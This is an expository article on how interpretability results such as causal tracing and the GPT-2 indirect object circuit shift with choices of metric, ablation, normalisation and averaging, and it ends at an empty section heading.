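# How far interpretability findings depend on the choice of summary statistic

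## What is measured, and where the choices lie

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining the network's internals. Researchers run a model on hundreds of prompts, alter one internal part at a time, and record what happens to the output. To draw conclusions from so many measurements, they reduce them to a few numbers, called summary statistics, such as the share of a behaviour that some part of the network accounts for. The term covers the metric, the baseline researchers compare it against, and the way they average it.

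Usually more than one summary statistic is defensible, and they do not always give the same result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, warned that earlier findings might be highly sensitive to choices that differed between teams. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still listed incompatible metrics and missing baselines among the field's problems. In each of the nine cases below, using a different but reasonable statistic changed a finding, or critics said it did.

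### Transformers, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Most of the networks in these cases are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. Every layer adds to the stream twice. First, attention heads move information between positions, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. The final state of the stream is the sum of its starting values and everything the components have added, so it makes sense to speak of a single component's contribution. Much of this literature relies on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

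After the last layer the model turns the stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but when only one token's logit increases, the change in that token's probability depends heavily on its initial probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

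A circuit is a subgraph of the network that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the paths that carry information between them. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers disable everything outside it and check how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers look for better units by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that approximates the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many dictionary entries at once. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope it will be monosemantic,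 meaning it stands for one concept. They score how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations separately from whether people can interpret its latents.

### The indirect object task

Several of the cases use the same small task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a competent model continues with "Mary". The prompt comes from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The task suits interpretability research because a simple rule solves it: give the name that appears only once.

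Even how well GPT-2 small appears to perform depends on the choice of statistic. Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name was 49%. The first figure compares Mary only with John. The second compares Mary with every token the model might have produced, and a sentence like this can continue in many ways that involve neither name.

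### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard way to find out which components matter for a behaviour. It needs a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, a near copy with a different correct answer. For the clean prompt above, a corrupted partner is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for", where the answer is now John. The procedure takes three runs:

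1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt and stores the output of each component.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt and records the model's answer.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's output with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream computes as normal.

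If the output of the patched run moves back towards Mary, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for all 144 heads produces a map of effects.

Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the restoring version denoising, and they stress that the two can give different results. If the output depends on components A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one damages the output. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works, while restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

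The corrupted prompt limits what the experiment can detect. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" changes who receives the flowers, but both prompts still call for a name and both still repeat one, so the experiment will not find components that handle those shared features. Miller and colleagues give a more drastic corruption with three unrelated names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This also removes the repetition, so the experiment can find components that detect repeated names.

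Ablation is the related practice of taking a component out of action. The simple versions differ in what they put in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the output the component had on another prompt, typically the corrupted one, which makes it the same operation as noising.

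*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for switching a component off. Later layers may have come to rely on the component's usual output.

### Three ways to score the output

After patching, a researcher needs a number for how much the output changed. Zhang and Nanda compare three such measures, shown below for the flowers prompt.

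Probability is P(Mary), and the effect of a patch is the gain over the corrupted run:

effect = P(Mary) in patched run − P(Mary) in corrupted run

Logit difference (LD) is the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one, and researchers usually express the effect as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

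A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour completely.

KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens, Q, lies from the clean run's distribution, P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

effect = KL(clean ‖ corrupted) − KL(clean ‖ patched)

Logit difference, P(Mary) and KL divergence measure different quantities. If a head raises the logits of Mary and John equally, the logit difference stays the same. P(Mary) rises, because both names become more likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and the KL divergence will normally change as well. Whether that head belongs in an account of the indirect object task depends on whether producing a name counts as part of the task.

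Logit difference also suits a transformer's additive structure, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on this task corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the logit of the wrong answer, which the corrupted prompt had raised, so the damage looks like recovery. KL divergence reflects every departure from the clean run, including many unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra work, and trusting logit difference most where they conflict.

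### Six choices between the network and the claim

The metric is only one of the decisions that stand between a network and a published sentence such as "these heads perform the task". There are six in all:

1. The intervention: which components the researcher alters, on which prompts, and what value goes in.
2. The output metric: probability, logit difference, KL divergence or something else.
3. The baseline for normalisation: what counts as 0% and what counts as 100%.
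4. The averaging: how scores from many prompts become one score.
5. The selection or threshold: how large an effect must be before a component counts.
6. The null baseline: what a random or untrained object would score on the same metric.

Miller and colleagues divide the intervention alone into six choices, including whether to alter whole components or only the connections between them, and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, says that papers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit.

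Normalisation can change a circuit's score even when the circuit stays the same, as an invented example shows. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has one of 3, dividing the second by the first gives a score of 75%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, first subtracts from both the logit difference that remains when every component is ablated. If that remaining difference is 1, the score falls to (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. If it is −1, because the ablation pushes the model towards the wrong name, the score rises to 80%.

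The order of averaging and dividing can matter more. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit has 4 and 0.5. Averaging each across prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25/2.55, or 88%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 80% and 500%, which average to 290%. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is near zero dominate the second calculation but have little effect on the first.

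Thresholds turn a graded result into a list. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. This rule is explicit, but it makes each head's status depend on the other heads, because one very large effect increases the standard deviation and can push a moderate effect below the threshold.

The null baseline is the choice that researchers most easily leave out. Without one, a 4% edge overlap (the overlap divided by the union) between two versions of the same circuit can look like a failure. At the level of detail that *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) uses, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so two random circuits of 200 edges each would share only about 0.3% on the same measure. An overlap of 4% is therefore far above chance, but it may still be far too little for anyone who wants to rely on the circuit, and a null baseline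 can't settle that.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Two statistics may disagree because both estimate the same quantity and at least one is inaccurate. Statisticians call the quantity that would answer the question the estimand, and the procedure for approximating it from data the estimator. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies both terms to interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explain what they mean for circuits, where the estimand is a component's average patching effect over all the prompts that represent the behaviour. Nobody can run all of those prompts, so researchers average over a sample, and they often replace exact patching with a faster approximation that uses gradients. Two teams with different samples or approximations can then report different scores for the same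 head. This difference comes from estimation error, which more prompts and exact computation will shrink, and it is meaningful to ask which team came closer to the estimand.

The other possibility is that the statistics measure different things. For example, Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. A circuit that leaves out the harmful heads might score 130% of the full model's logit difference, which is better than 100% under the first goal but 30 points off under the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two metrics, one that rewards performance and one that measures distance from the full model, each computed over a range of circuit sizes.

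More data will not reconcile two such numbers, because both can be exactly right. The problem also arises outside neural networks. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026), a paper on causal inference in general, warns that estimands can disagree qualitatively about the same unit in the same sample. In interpretability, the choice of question often looks like a technical setting. Miller and colleagues write of circuits, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." The two ways of averaging in the invented example above also answer different questions, though few readers would guess this from a methods section. One gives the circuit's share of the total logit difference, and the other gives its typical share on a single prompt.

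The cases that follow differ in whether the two statistics would still disagree if researchers had unlimited prompts and could compute everything exactly. If the disagreement would disappear, it was estimation error, and researchers should use the better estimate. If it would remain, the original claim was incomplete until someone said which question it answered. Some cases involve both.

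## Locating a fact in GPT-2: probability or logit difference

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle", so the link between the tower and the city must be stored somewhere in its 1.5 billion parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that the model recalls such facts mainly in early-to-middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject's name. Later work found that the layer range and the token position in this result depend on different measurement choices.

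Meng and colleagues used a version of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They added random Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input, instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer rose. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability from 27.0% to 8.5% on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token raised it by up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The MLP and attention figures come from restoring ten adjacent layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect.

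As a further test, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model places, for example, the Space Needle in Paris. The edits carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged. They also checked whether their maps depended on the noise by extending it to the token after the subject and by drawing it from two other distributions. The pattern remained, though the effects were smaller. But every variant still used noise and measured the result as a probability.

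### Swapping the subject instead of blurring it

Zhang and Nanda varied both choices. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, with the two prompts in each pair having the same length but different answers. One pair, for example, is about which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are in. In what they call symmetric token replacement, the corrupted prompt is the other prompt in the pair, so the input is always an ordinary sentence. They also ran the noise method on the same facts and patched MLP outputs in windows of five layers.

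Under noise, the effects at the subject's last token peaked clearly near layer 16, as in the original study. Under replacement, the peak hardly stood out with either probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher under noise than under replacement.

The metric made more difference to the token position. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens:

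| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With replacement, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only about a fifth more important by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens look more important than the last. This result is the hardest to interpret because noise produces no natural wrong answer to compare with, so Zhang and Nanda borrowed one from the paired prompt.

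Compared with noise, replacement flattens the peak across layers but gives a higher last-token ratio on both metrics. It therefore weakens one part of the original claim and strengthens another, so noise does not exaggerate every effect.

The result also depends on whether layers are restored singly or together in a window. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one by one, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Joint patching may stop corrupted information from flowing back in between the restored layers, or the layers may do something together that none can do alone, but in either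 case the result describes the window as a whole rather than any single layer.

### Why the two metrics part

An invented example with only two possible answers shows why probability and logit difference give different maps. The probability of the correct answer then depends only on the logit difference (LD):

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

Suppose that a component always adds or subtracts 2 logits:

| LD before | Push | P before | P after | Change in P |
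|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | +0.10 |
| −1 | +2 | 0.269 | 0.731 | +0.46 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.002 | −0.016 |

All three pushes are the same size in logit difference, but a component's measured effect on probability is over four times as large when the model is already close to switching answers. Using probability also increases the ratio of large effects to small ones. From a starting logit difference of −4, a push of 4 logits raises the probability by 0.48 and a push of 1 logit raises it by 0.03, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 16 to 1. This would help to explain why probability favours the subject's last token so strongly.

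Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability produces overly sharp maps for this reason. Discrete metrics, such as accuracy or the rank of the correct answer, are sharper still. A component that contributes a lot can score zero because it doesn't push the model over a threshold, while a minor one can get all the credit because it happens to come last. In their example, which patches GPT-2 medium on the Eiffel Tower's location, the rank changes suddenly around layer 15 and shows no effect elsewhere. They recommend including at least one metric that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits when exploring a model. Discrete metrics suit the later stage of confirming that a finished circuit gets the answer right.

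The last row of the table points to a different problem. A harmful component can't lower a probability that is already close to zero by very much, so researchers who rely on probability may not notice it. Zhang and Nanda found a real case on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second "John", patched each attention head in turn over 500 prompts, and listed the heads that passed their two-standard-deviation threshold. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, both starting from zero:

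| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
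| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Nine heads appear in the table, and four of them (5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7) appear in every row. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but every combination missed most of that circuit.

Under replacement, probability misses head 11.10. The correct name has an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so no patch can lower the average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of −0.027. Under noise, the corrupted probability is 0.13, so it can fall far enough for the head to be detected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither of the harmful heads, while logit difference still detected both.

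The choice of token to corrupt changed the list even more. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead of the second "John", they found all three name movers, the heads that copy the correct name into the output, by logit difference. Only one of these, 9.9, appears in the table above. Of the other heads in the table, only the two harmful ones appeared again.

### What noise does inside the model

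One entry in the table has the wrong sign. Head 0.10 normally helps with the task by signalling that a name has occurred twice, but when noise is added to the embeddings, it seems to hurt performance as measured by probability and KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They suspect that the noise breaks the head because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly.

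Zhang and Nanda found similar signs in later layers. On clean prompts, the name movers direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacement keeps this pattern but swaps the two names, whereas noise splits attention between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. They then restored the heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the wrong name. This recovered the full logit difference under replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean value) but only about half of it under noise (0.49).

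They call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task and a smaller model than the factual recall experiments. They think noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but say they do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always give stronger peaks, though. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave peaks up to 4 times as strong as noise did.

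Part of the gap might remain even if noise did no damage. Replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, whereas noise can remove it. The two methods then measure the recovery of different information, so their disagreement is not estimation error. The disagreement between probability and logit difference is not estimation error either.

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing words where a suitable substitute of equal length exists, and by adding noise otherwise. They prefer logit difference as the metric, consider KL divergence reasonable, and advise against probability. They also suggest patching single layers before trying windows of several layers, and corrupting different tokens where the prompt allows it.

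Changing the metric does not always change the results. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal vectors give nearly identical maps of the important components in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change whether it refuses requests, and finds that logit difference and a variant of KL divergence give similar results. Neither comparison includes the probability of a single answer, the metric Zhang and Nanda warn about.

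### The claim in newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from four families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar early MLP site. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects, and Choe and colleagues concluded that these layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do.

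Their own tests gave conflicting results on this point, however. In one, they restored a clean state but held a single attention or MLP layer at its corrupted value, choosing the layers where the effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, blocking the attention layer reduced the recovered probability by 8%, while blocking the MLP layer reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They put more trust in another test, in which they set outputs to zero across five adjacent layers. Early attention mattered again in that test. But the MLPs clearly matter in Qwen too, and how they rank against attention depends on which test one trusts.

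Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ranked them in the opposite order in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with the early MLP site first and early attention second. They found the same MLP site in Llama-3 and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo divided each fact's effect by the drop in probability that the noise caused, which Choe and colleagues did not do, so the difference could come from the normalisation or from the models. Both teams still used noise and probability for their tracing, so their results show how far the original pattern extends to new models, but not whether it holds under Zhang and Nanda's changes.

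### Whether the location tells anyone where to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that place should work best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

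Both teams could be right about their data because Meng and colleagues averaged over facts before comparing tracing with editing. On average, both methods pointed to similar layers. Hase and colleagues compared the methods fact by fact, the comparison that matters when choosing a layer for one particular fact.

The 94.7% should be read with caution because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of what the layer explains is probably the last layer's failure. This can't account for the whole result, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing contributed most clearly when they trained the model to give the true answer despite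 a noisy subject, which is almost the tracing experiment itself. They did not reject the tracing results, but concluded that "Causal Tracing answers a different question than model editing does".

Later work on editing supports them. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts about people in GPT-2 XL. The edits' success rate was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best single layer for all facts, and 0.69 when causal tracing was used to choose the layer. In Google's Gemma3-12B the figures were 0.93, 0.85 and 0.68. Datta and colleagues picked the best single layer using the test facts themselves, which favours it, but they found that layers chosen on other data generally did well.

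Tracing a single fact can also give unstable results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the layer that tracing identified for the Eiffel Tower's location moved from 16 to 12 to 20 as the prompt's wording changed. Researchers still use the method to choose where to edit. For example, *Moir* (2026) averages over many facts, finds a peak at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, and selects a block of six layers around it.

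Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. They looked for the smallest sets of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly, giving the other layers activations from a prompt about a different subject. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, and in about 80% of cases a different set of layers also produced the correct answer. An edit might therefore succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

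Hochman and colleagues counted a set of layers as sufficient if the model's top answer stayed correct. This criterion is discrete, so a skipped layer may still have contributed to the answer. They also tried a different intervention, giving the skipped layers a copy of the subject's own earlier state. The number of layers needed hardly changed, but in Llama the average layer at which the alternative routes ended rose from 13.9 to 17.7.

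## The score of the indirect object circuit

Causal tracing rates components one at a time, but a circuit is a claim about a set of components, so researchers score the whole set. In one of the best-known scores in the field, Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, on its own, kept 87% of the model's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Researchers who rescored the same circuit with other defensible procedures got scores from 64% to well over 100%.

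### The circuit and its 87%

The heads fall into seven classes. The table describes what they do on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary".

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
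| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal on and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are out of action |

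Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

*Interpretability in the Wild* scored the circuit by keeping each head only at the token positions where it plays its role in the circuit, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs, and mean-ablating the rest. It computed the means separately for each of its 15 sentence templates, using prompts with three unrelated names. The replacement values therefore preserved information about the grammar of each position, but not about which name was repeated. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value.

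"Interpretability in the Wild" left all the MLP layers running normally, so its score measures the 26 heads together with every MLP in the model. The MLPs are a large addition, because GPT-2 small can't do the task at all without the ones after the first layer.

The score was also not enough to determine which heads belong in the circuit. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, which makes it the better circuit by faithfulness alone. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because they also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing what was left. When they removed random heads or a whole class, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the 13-head circuit did not. But when they searched for the heads whose removal produced the largest gap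 between circuit and model, the gap for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

### Changing one choice at a time

Miller and colleagues rescored the 26-head circuit while varying the procedure:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut individual connections (edges) instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Stop distinguishing token positions | Lower |
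| Replace outputs with values from single prompts instead of means | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Test BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Divide on each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

The change from heads to edges matters most for the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a graph in which particular heads feed particular others, but they tested it by removing whole heads. Each remaining head could still read from all the earlier remaining heads, including through connections that aren't in the graph. Miller and colleagues cut those connections too. With the specified token positions, this version best represents the stated hypothesis. Its median score was well over 100%, and its average was close to 150%.

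At a score of 150%, the isolated circuit fails to match GPT-2 small because it prefers the right name more strongly than the model does. The graph must therefore leave out something that weakens this preference. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) identifies one such omission, using prompts that repeat both names, Mary and John. Such prompts are hard for GPT-2 small, which preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right one. The circuit does better than the model because its duplicate token heads receive input only from the second "John", so they can't signal that "Mary" is also repeated. Adding the missing path from the second "Mary" brought the circuit to 77% of the model's performance, closer than any other added path did.

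ABBA and BABA describe the order of the names, where A is the right answer. The flowers prompt is BABA, and would be ABBA if it began "When Mary and John". Wang and colleagues pooled the two orders, so their 87% depends partly on the proportion of each.

The size of the averaging set affects the score through estimation error. According to Miller and colleagues, the original means came from around seven prompts per template. A mean over so few prompts is noisy and still reflects the particular names in them. The score rose steadily as the set grew, so some of the missing 13% probably came from noise in the means. The other choices in the table change what the score measures, so adding prompts would not reconcile the scores they produce.

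The circuit's score was lower with single-prompt values than with means, and the drop was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated heads but not when they ablated edges. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found a large drop for heads. On a corrected score that gives a fully ablated model 0%, the circuit got 96% with means, 91% with fitted constants (optimal ablation) and 64% with values from single prompts. In tiny transformers compiled from known programs, Miller and colleagues found that the replacement value also determines which circuit is correct.

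These choices can also change which of two circuits scores better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made altered copies of the indirect object circuit, all of the same size, by swapping some of its 963 edges for others. They scored each copy by its KL divergence from the full model, then checked how often it gave the model's own answer on new prompts, always using resample ablation for the check. When the score also used resampled values, it favoured the copy that did worse on the check in 6.1% of pairs. When the score used means, this happened in 24.7% of pairs, and the favoured copy then matched the model's answer 6.3 percentage points less often on average. The check used resampling, which gave scores based on resampling an advantage. The higher rate for means therefore shows that the two ablations rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is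 right.

### The docstring and sports circuits

Miller and colleagues did the same with two more circuits. One of them, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer model without MLPs and completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next argument. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who found it, specified its edges and token positions but tested it by resampling whole heads at all positions. Their score was the share of prompts on which the right argument had the highest logit.

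Cutting edges made the docstring circuit look worse when the replacement values were resampled and better when they were means. Restricting the circuit to its specified positions lowered its score sharply, although the same restriction had raised the score of the indirect object circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the docstring heads contribute significantly at positions the circuit leaves out.

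Zhang and colleagues rescored this circuit by logit difference and got 102% with mean ablation and 77% with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on only 77% of the prompts that the model answers correctly and 36% of those it gets wrong, even though the 102% score looks close to perfect.

The sports circuit is a part of the language model Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% with resampled values and far higher with means. This is because a resampled value comes from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so it pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer, while a mean favours none of the three sports. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

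### One average, many prompts

The last row of the table above concerns arithmetic alone. Suppose that the full model and the circuit have these logit differences on three prompts:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Circuit / model | Circuit − model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% | +1 |
| Mean | 2.83 | 2.5 | 150% | −0.33 |

Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which here gives 2.5/2.83, or 88%. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives 150%. The two are connected, because the ratio of means is itself an average of the three ratios, weighted by the model's logit difference on each prompt:

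ratio of means = sum of (model's difference on the prompt / model's total difference) × (ratio on the prompt)

The weights are 47%, 47% and 6%, so the third prompt has little effect. In the mean of ratios, each prompt has a weight of 33%, and the third dominates the result. The median ratio gives a third result, 75%.

The last column of the table shows that the circuit is wrong by a full logit on every prompt, which can't be seen from either average. The errors have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the average gap is only a third of a logit. Averaging the absolute gaps would give 1.

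Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores on the real prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In their view, a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, and researchers should report the worst case as well as the average.

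In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replied that this spread is "largely benign". They built a separate circuit for every prompt, so that no circuit had to fit more than one, and the scores still varied enormously. On one prompt that tests whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to a singular or plural subject, a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal score of 100% by 27 percentage points, and larger circuits missed it by as much as 8,000.

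Extreme scores like this came mostly from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, as on the third prompt in the invented example. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on the indirect object task and in a second model. They suggest scoring faithfulness more leniently on prompts where the model's effect is small.

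Their explanation accounts well for the scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It is less convincing for the spread of the middle half of the prompts, which a few tiny denominators can't widen much. Wu and colleagues also studied circuits they had found with their own method, not the circuit that Wang and colleagues published.

KL divergence avoids the problem because calculating it doesn't require dividing by the model's effect. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports its distribution over a million random pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. For the indirect object and docstring circuits, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations above the mean. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution would typically be almost five standard deviations above the mean, so the high standard deviation is better evidence than these extremes that the match varies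 from prompt to prompt.

Zhang and colleagues compared the circuit with the model on individual prompts more directly, by checking whether the two make the same mistakes. In one of their test sets, GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. A program that always gave the right name would score 100% and 0%, so the circuit behaves more like a correct solution to the task than like GPT-2 small.

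The circuit still reproduced errors less often than correct answers when Zhang and colleagues compared cases in which the two names were equally close. They controlled for closeness because models tend to make mistakes when the names are almost tied, and a small disturbance can then change the answer. They also searched for missing heads, and adding 63 pairs of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Researchers who use an average logit difference have little reason to look for these heads, because the model gets less than 1% of prompts wrong.

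### What counts as zero

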